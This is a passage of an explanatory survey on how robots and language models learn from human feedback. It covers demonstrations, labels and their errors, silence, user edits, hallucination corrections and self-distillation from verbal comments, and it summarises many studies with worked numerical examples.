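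The researchers also built a practical version of their algorithm, HELiX, in which a language model generates several explanations of the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest predicted reward under any of them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HELiX scored higher in Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did when it reasoned to a single answer.

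### Which rankings hold up?

The theory counts rounds of feedback, but writing out ten correct steps takes longer than pressing a button. By the writing times above, a full answer is worth the time only if it teaches a model at least as much as two and a half sets of marked errors. None of these studies timed the same people teaching the same task with each kind of feedback until the learners performed equally well.

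The best-supported finding is that people can judge or criticise a piece of writing faster than they can produce a good one. It is also fairly safe to say that naming an action takes less effort than judging actions one at a time, if the teacher knows the right one and can pick it from a short list. Simple arithmetic and two small user studies support this, although in each study the agent also used the two kinds of feedback differently. Feedback that locates a mistake should also take less effort overall than single verdicts on long answers, because it leaves the learner far fewer possibilities to search.

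How demonstrations, comparisons and comments rank by effort depends on the task. A demonstration is efficient for someone who can perform the task well, but the teacher in CLIC's ball-catching experiment could not give one. Learning from comparisons can take ten questions or 153, depending on how the robot chooses the questions. Comments were easy for the people with paralysis to give, but the robot could use them only because a language model had first turned them into rules.

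## What happens when the teacher is wrong, inconsistent or silent?

The amount of feedback, in minutes or bits, is a poor measure of its quality. Teachers press the wrong button, misunderstand the task, contradict each other, react late and stop responding. Each of these failures affects a learner differently, and many algorithms allow only for wrong button presses.

| Failure | Example | Does a single error rate describe it? |
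| --- | --- | --- |
| Random slip | The owner presses "right" once when they meant "wrong" | Yes |
| Repeated mistake | The owner thinks the laptop is waterproof and approves every crossing | No, because the errors all have the same cause |
| Disagreement | One owner wants the cup to go left, another wants it to go right | Only if there is one right answer and each owner has their own error rate |
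| Delay | "Wrong" arrives when the arm has already left the laptop | No, because the label lands on a different move |
| Silence | The owner says nothing | No, because there is no label |

When a robot repeats the same route, delayed feedback produces the same error every time rather than random noise. If the robot always passes over the laptop and then hands over the cup, a teacher who says "wrong" one move late will always seem to be objecting to the handover. After ten trips, the robot has recorded ten complaints about the handover, which the teacher didn't mind.

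When teachers disagree, their labels can cancel out and hide a preference they share. Suppose one owner labels the left-hand detour "right" and the right-hand detour "wrong", and the other does the opposite. Each detour has a net score of zero, the same as going straight over the laptop. An algorithm that only counts labels gives all three moves equal probability, so the robot crosses the laptop a third of the time, though neither owner wants it to.

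MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's response to a step depends on how the learner was behaving before, so a changed label isn't always an error.

### Ten repetitions of one mistake

Suppose the owner's labels are correct 80% of the time, and the owner labels crossing the laptop "right" ten times. Advise, the algorithm that treats labels as evidence, multiplies the odds in favour of crossing by 0.8/0.2 = 4 for each label, so ten labels multiply them by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

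This is correct if the owner judges the move independently each time, with a 20% chance of a mistake. If the owner judged it once and then repeated that judgment, the ten labels are either all right or all wrong. The chance that they are wrong is still 20%, so ten labels give no more information than one.

Most people probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the owner has a 10% chance of misjudging the move permanently and, separately, a 12.5% chance of pressing the wrong button each time. Any one label is still correct 80% of the time. If the crossing was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the probability that it is good becomes:

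| "Right" labels in a row | Only random slips | One judgement, repeated | Some of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 80% | 90% |

In the last column, the probability never rises above 90%, because further labels can rule out slips but not a misconception. A method that counts all ten labels as separate observations also overrides what the robot has learned from its own experience. If the robot had given the crossing a probability of 1%, the ten labels would raise that to 99.99%.

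In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues used the same kind of formula with labels from real people. They acknowledge in a footnote that someone who has misjudged an action in a particular state once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

### How much bad advice can a learner take?

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, studied random errors in advice to a simulated robot that wipes a table. The trainer was another agent that had already learned the task. They varied how often the trainer gave advice, how often the advice was correct and how often the learner followed it (which they call obedience). Some wrong moves, such as trying to pick up the cup while holding the sponge, ended the attempt with a penalty.

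When the trainer advised on a quarter of moves and was right 75% of the time, learners did no better than those without a trainer. The result was similar at 80% accuracy, but at 95% learners did about as well as with perfect advice. More frequent advice didn't make up for errors. When the trainer was right 75% of the time, advising more often slightly reduced the learners' reward.

Learners that followed only 25% of the advice did much better than fully obedient ones when the advice was poor. A rough calculation shows why. Over 20 moves, a trainer that advises on a quarter of them and is right 75% of the time gives 1.25 wrong instructions on average. A fully obedient learner has a 28% chance of following no wrong instructions, while a learner that obeys a quarter of the time has a 73% chance. But the less obedient learner also ignores three quarters of the good advice. When the advice was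 perfect, full obedience worked best, although learners that followed only 25% of it still earned much more than those learning alone.

The experiment also shows that a successful agent can be a poor teacher. One agent earned a total reward of 333 in training by nearly always taking the shortest route through the task. Another earned −13 but had explored both routes about equally. Learners advised by the second agent learned faster and earned more, because that agent could also help when they strayed from the shortest route. The first agent had never visited some of those states, so it had little basis for advice there.

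Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, were more optimistic. They conclude that a learner can get some benefit from any adviser that is right more than 50% of the time. Their agent saw a copy of the video game Minecraft through its own eyes and had to find an object in a maze. Apart from random exploration, it used two checks to decide whether to follow the adviser or its own neural network:

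- **Confidence.** The agent is more likely to follow advice when its network is predicting badly. The probability is 1 when the network's error is the highest so far, and about 30% when the error is 1% of that.
- **Consensus.** The agent becomes slightly more likely to follow advice each time the adviser and the network choose the same action, and slightly less likely each time they differ.

The agent learned the harder of two mazes faster and more reliably with accurate advice than with none. With random advice, it did about as well as with none. The two studies may differ on how accurate an adviser has to be because a wrong turn in the maze usually wasted only a few steps, while a wrong move in the cleaning task could end the attempt.

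The second check, the consensus check, is meant to let the agent ignore advice that its experience contradicts. But early in training the network has learned almost nothing, so a good adviser will often disagree with it. The check slightly slowed learning when the advice was accurate, and it seemed to cancel the benefit of advice as accuracy fell. Lin and colleagues say it is unclear how much the check helps. The adviser was a program that made random errors, so the 50% figure doesn't apply to a person who is wrong about the same corner every time.

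### People against a simulated teacher

Cederborg's team recruited 26 volunteers to label videos of Pac-Man. The character paused after each move, giving them time to press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action", which largely removed the problem of delay. A simulated teacher labelled the same videos by comparing each move with a strategy that always won.

The researchers then trained new agents, which learned from the game's own rewards and from one fixed set of labels. They assumed that 70% of labels were correct. Every agent eventually learned to play well, so the researchers compared average scores over the first 1,000 games:

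| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do best. But it had only one winning strategy and criticised any move that departed from it, so it repeatedly and wrongly rejected good moves from other winning strategies. People could recognise several good strategies and were more tolerant. A program that accepted every winning move might still have done better than the people.

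The paper's margins of error treat 30 training runs from each person's labels as separate samples, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But even if all the variation came from differences between people, the margins for the human average would be about 6 points on the first board and 22 on the second, smaller than its leads of 18 and 41 points over the simulated teacher.

### What silence means

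Participants gave no label for 30% of the moves on average. After the first round, the researchers told 13 participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. They asked this group to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and "correct" only when they were sure that a move was the best. They told the other 13 that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and asked them to press "correct" for any reasonable move and "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then labelled mirror images of the videos they had already seen.

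The first set of instructions made the labels less useful, and the second made little difference. A likely reason for the first result is that the instructions told people to criticise moves that were good enough, much as the simulated teacher did, though the experiment didn't test this.

Cederborg and colleagues also tried treating each silence as either approval or criticism. With their 70% setting, a silence read as approval raises the probability that a move is good from 50% to 70%, and one read as criticism lowers it to 30%. Agents learned faster when they read silence as approval, even if the teachers had been told that silence would count as criticism.

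This doesn't prove that people who stay silent approve of a move. The videos showed fairly good play, and a random player almost always dies. Labelling every move in the videos "good", without consulting anyone, also worked significantly better than labelling every move "bad". If the videos had shown a terrible player, treating silence as approval could have done harm.

Asking for a label whenever the person is quiet produces more data, but the data may be worse. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people sort crates in virtual reality while a robot carried the crates back and forth. Participants judged whether the robot kept enough distance. One group could comment at any time, and the other had to answer a prompt after every third crate.

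| | Chose when to comment | Answered prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share that were positive | 78% | 93% |

People's unprompted comments matched their later reports of how safe they had felt much better than their answers to prompts did. Mental workload did not clearly differ between the groups. Prompts may have missed problems because they appeared after the robot had finished a delivery, when people were reacting to the latest event. The question may also have encouraged a "yes", since the robot always stopped before a collision. Coroiu and colleagues excluded the four of their 48 participants who gave no feedback, so the comparison covers only the 44 who gave some. They also didn't train a robot on the comments.

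### Estimating each teacher's reliability

The Advise algorithm requires a value for how often a teacher is right, and Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) introduces a version that estimates this value for each teacher during training.

The robot starts by combining the teacher's labels with its own experience of reward to estimate P, the probability that an action is the best one. It then updates its estimate of the teacher's consistency C for that action:

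C = [ P × ("right" labels) + (1 − P) × ("wrong" labels) ] / (all labels)

Suppose the owner has approved of going left eight times and disapproved twice. If the robot is 90% sure that left is best, it estimates C at (7.2 + 0.2)/10 = 0.74. If it is only 10% sure, the estimate is 0.26. The robot repeats the two steps, since a new C changes P, and averages the results over the states it visits. It then multiplies the evidence from all its teachers, using a separate C for each.

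The researchers tested this in a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated teachers, whose labels were correct between 20% and 90% of the time. The agent's estimates of C all approached the true values, and it learned faster than an agent that assumed C was 0.8 for every teacher. A teacher who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to believe the opposite of what they said. When an agent wrongly assumed C was 0.8 for a single unreliable teacher, it performed far worse.

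The robot can't tell from the labels alone how reliable its teacher is. Someone who is right 80% of the time about a good move gives the same labels as someone who is right 20% of the time about a bad one. The robot uses its reward to distinguish them, which works only if the reward is sound. If the designer rewarded only speed, an owner who keeps objecting to the laptop crossing may look unreliable, and the robot could start treating their "wrong" as a recommendation. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that a low estimate of the teacher's reliability should prompt the people in charge to check both the teacher and the reward.

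A single average per teacher also hides repeated mistakes. Suppose the owner is right about nine moves in ten and always wrong about the tenth. The robot correctly estimates C at 0.9, so each label multiplies the odds in favour of the owner's answer by 9. Ten labels for the misjudged move multiply them by about 3.5 billion. This error is worse than when the robot assumed 0.8, even though 0.9 is a more accurate estimate of the owner's overall reliability. Yamagata and colleagues propose separate estimates for groups of states as future work.

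### Letting old advice fade

An agent that stores advice can repeat a teacher's mistake every time it returns to the state where the advice was given. Probabilistic policy reuse limits the damage by making the agent less likely to follow stored advice as time passes. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learning to drive an underpowered car up a hill followed stored advice 80% of the time at first, then relied more and more on its own policy. It did better than both an agent that always followed stored advice and one with no adviser.

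In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021) adapted the method to tasks in which an agent rarely sees the same state twice. Their agent groups similar states and reuses advice within each group. It learned to balance a pole and to steer a simulated household robot better than an agent that used each piece of advice only once. One simulated adviser gave advice as accurately and as often as the people who named actions in Bignold and colleagues' trial.

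Grouping can spread a mistake as well as prolong it. If the robot puts two desks in the same group and only one has a laptop, advice that is right for one desk may be wrong for the other. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) reports that the accuracy of the grouping greatly affects how fast the agent learns. Advice fades with age regardless of its quality, so the agent gradually stops using good advice too.

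### Overestimating how careful people are

Methods that infer a person's goal need a similar setting, β, for how reliable the person is. Many researchers set it to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found that setting it too high does more harm than setting it too low.

Suppose the robot considers two explanations equally likely: either the owner values the left-hand route at 1 and the right-hand route at 0, or the reverse. The owner really prefers left. After they demonstrate one of the routes, the robot's belief in the true explanation becomes:

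| Assumed β | After a correct demonstration | After a mistaken one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

With a low β, the robot learns slowly, but a correct demonstration still shifts it toward the true goal, whereas with a high β one clumsy demonstration nearly rules that goal out. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true goal shrinks exponentially as β rises. They also show that if the person never errs, the true goal remains among the best explanations at any β.

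Setting β low also has disadvantages when the robot chooses which questions to ask. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable and demonstrations were not. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and asked worse questions.

To measure β, the researchers gave people a known goal and checked how well their feedback matched it. For example, an owner might steer the cup to a marked spot a few times. The test used only 20 pieces of feedback of each kind, but it assumes that people are as careful with an assigned goal as with their own.

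Fitting β also helped with some simulated people whose errors weren't random, such as those who cared too much about immediate results. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of a good outcome. An owner who believes the cup can't spill will consistently choose risky routes, and the robot can't learn from any value of β that the cause is a false belief about spills. Even where fitting helped, a robot that knew the exact bias often did much better.

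### Recent tests with real people

Inconsistent feedback doesn't always ruin learning. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated attempts by a simulated arm to reach a target. They often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar rewards from the task itself. Agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on consistent, simulated ratings. Some of the variation may reflect qualities that people noticed but the reward didn't measure.

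In the robot-arm study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, some conflicts between the participants and the finished policies arose although neither side was wrong. Both succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time, but they often preferred different actions in the same state, such as grasping an object from opposite sides. A robot that treats every correction as the only right answer then receives contradictory feedback, as the Pac-Man agents did from a teacher that knew one winning strategy.

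The study also shows that results from simulated teachers can mislead researchers. HG-DAgger, which copies people's corrections, looked better when the simulated person reacted to individual bad actions, while HIL-SERL, which learns from the task reward, looked better when the simulated takeovers came at random times. When four real people supervised the training, HIL-SERL failed to learn within the time allowed. HG-DAgger learned something, but copying poor corrections held it back.

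## How do edits to a text train a language model?

Someone who edits an email drafted by a language model usually just wants to send a better email, unlike people who supervise a robot's training, who have agreed to teach it. A company that runs a writing assistant can therefore collect many edits without paying anyone to label data, and its users have their own reasons to get the text right.

Each edit provides three pieces of text, as in this short email:

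| | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | Tell Priya that the meeting is now on Thursday |
| Model's draft | Dear Priya, I hope you are well. The meeting is now on Thursday. Kind regards, Sam |
| Sam's version | Hi Priya, the meeting is now on Thursday. Sam |

### Three uses of one edit

The simplest way to use the edit is to train the model to imitate Sam's version. Training makes the model more likely to write that text in response to the same prompt, and doesn't use the draft. This is behavioural cloning, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning when the learner is a language model.

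A developer can also treat the edit as a preference for Sam's version over the draft and train on it with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This assumes only that Sam's version is better than the draft, not that it is the best possible email.

Alternatively, the size of the edit can serve as a penalty. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Sam replaced "Dear" and deleted "I hope you are well" and "Kind regards", which makes 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 word changes to a 16-word draft, or 0.5 per word. A second model learns to predict this penalty for any draft, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write drafts that keep it low. The count is a crude measure of how much a change matters, because correcting a wrong day would add only 1, the same as replacing "Dear".

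### When each use works

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses all three uses in one setting. The model first trains on a log of past edits. It then writes for users over a limited number of rounds, aiming to keep the total amount of editing they do low.

The theory needs an assumption about how people edit. Let q(y → y′) be the probability that the user changes text y into text y′, and let π* be the ideal policy. Then

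q(y → y′) / q(y′ → y) = π*(y′) / π*(y)

If the ideal policy would write Sam's version four times as often as the draft, Sam is four times as likely to change the draft into that version as to change that version into the draft. Misra and colleagues also assume that the user will turn any draft into the best possible text in a single edit with probability at least p.

Under these assumptions, editing shrinks the distance between the model's writing and the ideal by at least the fraction p. Suppose the distance starts at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If p is 0.75, the edited texts are at most 0.2 from the ideal, but if p is 0.1, they may still be 0.72 away. A model that imitates the edited texts perfectly ends up as far from the ideal as they are, and more edits of the same kind won't bring it closer.

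Preference learning doesn't have this limit, so it can work even when people make only partial improvements. But the log has to cover the kinds of text that the trained model might write, and training needs more data as coverage gets worse. Learning from cost also avoids the limit, and it is the best choice when the other two uses work poorly, the original model already writes good texts often enough, and a simple function can predict the cost.

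Misra and colleagues tried two ways of combining these uses of edits. The first adds together the training objectives for imitation and preference. The second trains separate policies and chooses among them while people are using the system. Each time, it picks the policy with the lowest average edit cost, after subtracting a bonus for policies it has rarely tried.

The experiments used summaries and emails, with Llama 3.1 8B as the writer and a larger language model as the user. The simulated user had hidden preferences for each type of document, such as bullet points or a casual tone. A thorough editor applied all of them, while a partial editor applied a random selection. Each writer trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails from one of these editors, then wrote 200 new texts for the thorough editor. The table gives the average number of word changes per word of the draft,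 which can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

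As the theory predicts, imitation did much worse on summaries when it learned from a partial editor than from a thorough one. The theory doesn't explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training when it learned from the thorough editor. Adding the objectives together worked best on summaries, while DPO worked best on emails, slightly with the thorough editor and clearly with the partial one.

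Choosing among policies was never the best method, but in the table it trails the best by at most 0.08, compared with 0.15 for adding the objectives. The two are almost equal, at 0.159 and 0.161, on the paper's own measure of the worst gap, which seems to take the largest gap in each run before averaging. The pattern was similar when a different language model simulated the user at test time.

The researchers didn't test training on cost because it was hard to implement. DPO and the added objectives also produced models that tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before scoring, so the results understate this problem.

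### Learning from small improvements

The corrections given to the preference perceptron only have to be improvements. Shivaswamy and Joachims call this approach coactive learning. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the perceptron's regret bound to more complex models and introduces CoRLL, a version for language models. The model writes one or more drafts and shows the user the one it rates highest. The user improves it, and DPO trains the model to prefer the improved text.

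Another language model played the user. The researchers had already trained this "expert" for the task, and it usually supplied the first of its own texts that was better than the draft by its own standard. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on ordinary pairwise preferences, where the expert chose between two of the learner's drafts. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model beat its starting version:

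| Feedback | Summaries | Assistant answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improved texts | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Improved texts, including failed improvements | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Choices between two drafts | 56.0% | 54.4% |

The models learned more from improved texts because these contained writing they might not have produced themselves. A real user who changes only a few words provides less such writing, although the summarization model still improved when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens.

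The second row suggests that the method tolerates many errors. Late in training, more than 35% of the "improved" summaries and more than 45% of the "improved" assistant answers were worse than the drafts they replaced. But each of these was the best of several failed attempts to improve a draft, so most were probably only slightly worse. The result may not hold for bigger mistakes, such as replacing a correct fact with a false one.

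### Putting the preference into words

A company with millions of users may not want to train a separate model for each of them. Training can also undo safety work that the company did before release. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, leave the model unchanged and use edits to write a description of what the user likes. Their framework is called PRELUDE, and their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

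1. Find the past tasks most similar to the new one, and combine the descriptions stored with them.
2. Add the combined description to the prompt and write a draft.
3. If the user makes a substantial edit, ask the language model what preference would explain it, and store the answer.
4. If the user changes little or nothing, store the description that produced the draft.

CIPHER might infer "informal, brief, no closing phrase" from Sam's edit. Sam can read and correct this description, which is impossible with a change to the model's weights.

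Gao and colleagues measured the total edit distance, how many tokens the system processed, and whether each description was closer to the user's true preference for that type of document than to their preferences for other types. GPT-4 acted as both the writer and the user. Over 200 summaries, CIPHER reduced the edit distance from about 48,300 tokens to 33,000, a fall of 31%. For emails it fell by 73%, from 31,100 to 8,400. When the writer was given the true preferences, the edit distance was 6,600 for summaries and 1,900 for emails. Descriptions that ignored the type of document made summaries worse than no learning, because a style that suits one type can be wrong for another.

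In one test, three people edited summaries to fit an assigned preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from the model that was given the preference.

In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found problems with both the algorithm and the test. Edit distance was only weakly related to the quality of the inferred descriptions (a correlation of −0.43), and two drafts based on the same description could require very different amounts of editing. Their method, PROSE, writes a text from its description, compares it with the user's text and revises the description, up to five times. It then removes any preference that the user's other texts don't support.

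On a scale where 0% means no knowledge of the user and 100% means being told their true preferences, PROSE reached 73% and CIPHER 40%. However, putting samples of the user's writing into the prompt reached 84%, and combining the samples with PROSE reached 88%. A written description still has advantages, because the user can read it and it takes up about a tenth as much of the prompt as the samples do.

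### Correcting only the false words

Some developers pay people to make edits for a specific purpose. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) wanted to reduce hallucinations, such as descriptions of people who aren't in the picture, in a model that answers questions about images. Annotators rewrote only the false parts of about 1,400 responses. The responses averaged 64 words and between two and three corrected passages.

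When people choose between two separate descriptions, the texts may differ in style, length and several facts, and the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. With a correction, nearly everything else stays the same. RLHF-V also gives the changed words more weight. In place of the usual log probability of a response, its version of DPO uses

[ (log probability of unchanged words) + 5 × (log probability of changed words) ] / [ (number of unchanged words) + 5 × (number of changed words) ]

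If annotators change 8 words of a 64-word description, this formula raises those words' share of the total weight from the usual 12.5% to 42%.

People then checked the model's responses to 146 prompts. The share that contained a false object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative drop of 34.8%, which is the paper's headline figure. The share with a hallucination of any kind fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, but half of that improvement came from extra training on ordinary questions and answers about images. The corrections probably caused the drop in false objects, because the extra training didn't reduce them. Plain DPO on the same corrections, without the weighting, reached 57.5% for hallucinations of any kind, or about three more faulty responses out of 146, so the weighting made little difference.

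The model learned as much from 200 corrections as from about ten times as many rankings collected by another project. These results are from 2023, when GPT-4V, one of the best models, hallucinated in 45.9% of its responses to the same prompts.

Later work questioned whether DPO is a good way to learn from corrected text. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, point out that a correction may be text the model was very unlikely to write itself. Such text is hard to learn with DPO, which penalises drift from the starting model. They report that RLAIF-V, which compares two of the model's own responses, clearly outperforms methods based on corrections, including RLHF-V. But if both responses contain the same false statement, comparing them can't remove it.

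Yang and colleagues' solution is to train the model to imitate the corrected texts first, so that it becomes likely to write them, and then apply DPO. Using 4,800 examples corrected by GPT-4V, they report hallucination rates 13.26% and 5.39% lower on two tests than the previous best method, which used 16,000. Misra and colleagues similarly found that combining imitation with preference training worked best on summaries. Plain DPO reduced hallucinations in the RLHF-V experiments, so Yang and colleagues' theory goes too far if it implies that DPO can't learn from corrections at all.

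### When the editor knows more than the model

Suppose Sam also adds "in room 4" to the email. The prompt didn't mention a room, so the model could only have guessed the number. If it is trained to imitate Sam's version, it may learn to make up room numbers.

Clinicians often make this kind of edit. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 patient visits in which software drafted a note and a clinician edited it. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the software's input didn't support, for example because the clinician had seen something that nobody mentioned.

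Real edits of this kind aren't public, so the researchers simulated them for the training experiments. They had GPT-5.5 revise drafts about 5,821 hospital stays to match the summaries clinicians had written. A busy clinician would probably have changed less of the text. Three small models trained on the revised drafts covered more of what clinicians considered important but also made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

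The researchers then had GPT-5.5 compare every change with the patient's records and undo the unsupported ones. Models trained on these filtered edits kept most of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners also checked the models' summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight cases, the original model's summary was better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine.

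For one of the models, the filter matched clinicians' judgments about whether the records supported a change on 78% of changes. It matched them on only 52% when the question was whether a change was a personal preference or a general improvement, and the clinicians often disagreed with each other about this too.

### What people leave unchanged

People also don't make every edit they would like. Sam may dislike the phrase "is now on" but not enough to retype it. Misra and colleagues' partial editor represents this behaviour but skips preferences at random. A real person probably skips the same minor ones every time, so those preferences might never appear in the log.

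The draft can also influence what people write. Starting from a blank page, Sam might have written "Meeting's moved to Thursday!" With a draft on the screen, Sam keeps most of its wording, and imitation then trains the model on its own phrases as if Sam had chosen them. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues show this anchoring effect with a simulated user, so in their PLUME test the user writes each text without seeing the model's draft. This avoids anchoring but loses the main advantage of edits, that people make them anyway.

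An unedited draft is even harder to interpret. The person may have loved it, found it good enough or sent it without reading it. Suppose half of all drafts are good, and people correct every bad draft they read and leave the good ones alone. If they read every draft, all the unedited ones are good, but if they send 30% of drafts unread, only 77% of the unedited ones are good.

The three uses of an edit treat an unedited draft differently. Imitation treats it as a perfect example, and learning from cost gives it the best possible score, 0. DPO learns nothing from it, because the preferred and rejected texts are identical. Unread drafts therefore don't mislead DPO, but it also can't learn from a draft the user liked. CIPHER keeps using the description behind an unedited draft, so a mistaken description can survive because nobody read the result. A bad draft may also go unedited because the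 user read it and asked for changes in a follow-up message instead.

Other behaviour might help to distinguish approval from neglect. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where 59 people were looking as they read a chatbot's answers. Adding these signals to the text raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting people's preferences from 55% to 64%. But the participants were judging answers, and someone about to send an email may read it differently.

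## How does a language model learn from a comment in words?

Sam could reply "shorter, please" instead of editing the email to Priya. Replying takes less effort, but the model has to work out which words were the problem and what to write instead.

### Training on a revised answer

An older approach turns the comment into a new answer and trains the model on that. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* calls it imitation learning from language feedback:

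1. The model writes a draft, and a person comments on it.
2. A model rewrites the draft in light of the comment.
3. A language model checks the revision by answering a yes/no question, such as whether the new text incorporates the feedback.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model to write the revision in response to the original request, without the comment.

The model should then write short emails even when nobody asks for them. But this training is behavioural cloning, with the revision as the demonstration, so it doesn't use the draft and gives the changed words no extra weight.

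*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) belongs to another line of work, which needs no revision. It trains what Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call a feedback-conditioned policy. The developer puts the comment before the answer and trains the model to predict the answer from the request and the comment. If one email received the comment "too long" and another received "perfect, thanks", the model learns what kind of email goes with each comment. When the model later writes for Sam, the developer adds "perfect, thanks" to the prompt to get that kind of email.

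Bad answers are useful here because they show the model what "too long" looks like. But Hübotter and colleagues point out that these methods don't use the comment to identify which parts of a bad answer were at fault.

### Scoring every word with the same model

Hübotter and colleagues' own method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), does use it that way. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher model gives to each possible next token. In self-distillation, one model plays both parts. The teacher differs only in having the comment in its prompt. The method works as follows:

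1. The model writes an answer.
2. A person or a program comments on it.
3. The developer adds the comment to the request and runs the same answer through the model again. The model writes nothing new. It only calculates how probable each token would have been if it had seen the comment beforehand.
4. The algorithm compares the two probabilities of each token and uses the result as that token's advantage:

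A(token) = log [ P(token, with the comment) / P(token, without the comment) ]

5. Training makes tokens with a higher advantage more likely and those with a lower one less likely.

Both probabilities also depend on the request and on the text so far. Here are three tokens from the draft "Dear Priya, I hope you are well. The meeting is now on Thursday", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Without the comment | With "shorter, please" | Advantage |
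| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I", after "Dear Priya," | 60% | 15% | −1.39 |
| "hope", after "I" | 90% | 88% | −0.02 |
| The full stop after "Thursday" | 60% | 90% | +0.41 |

Sam didn't object to any particular word, but "I" gets nearly all the blame because it started a pleasantry. After "I", the word "hope" is likely whether or not Sam wants a short email, so "hope" gets almost no blame. The full stop gets credit because it ended a sentence that could have gone on.

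SDPO also scores tokens that the model could have written but didn't. Suppose that, after "Dear Priya,", the student gives "I" a probability of 60%, "The" 20% and all other words together 20%, while the teacher, which sees the comment, gives them 15%, 70% and 15%. If the other words are treated as one option, one update with a step size of 1 lowers the student's probability of "I" to 43% and raises that of "The" to 33%. If the teacher stays fixed, further updates bring the student closer to the teacher's probabilities.

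In a real example, Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function that returned all the numbers from 1 to n, and then received the comment "Don't include n." The recalculated probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range, although nobody had shown the model a corrected version.

The method needs protection against instability. Only the student's side of the comparison receives updates, since otherwise the teacher could learn to ignore the comment. But the teacher shares the student's weights, so it still changes after every update. When Hübotter and colleagues let it change this way, accuracy on a set of programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A teacher whose weights were a slow-moving average of the student's reached 49.3%, and one that never changed reached 48.8%.

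### Where the parallels with COACH and DAgger break

Convergent COACH, the algorithm in which a person's feedback f stands in for the advantage, uses nearly the same update:

| Algorithm | Change to the policy |
| --- | --- |
| Convergent COACH | α × f × ∇π / π |
| SDPO | α × A × ∇π / π |

In COACH the person supplies the number, while in SDPO the person writes a comment and the model uses it to work out a number for every token. If the model misunderstands the comment, the numbers will be wrong even though the person made no mistake.

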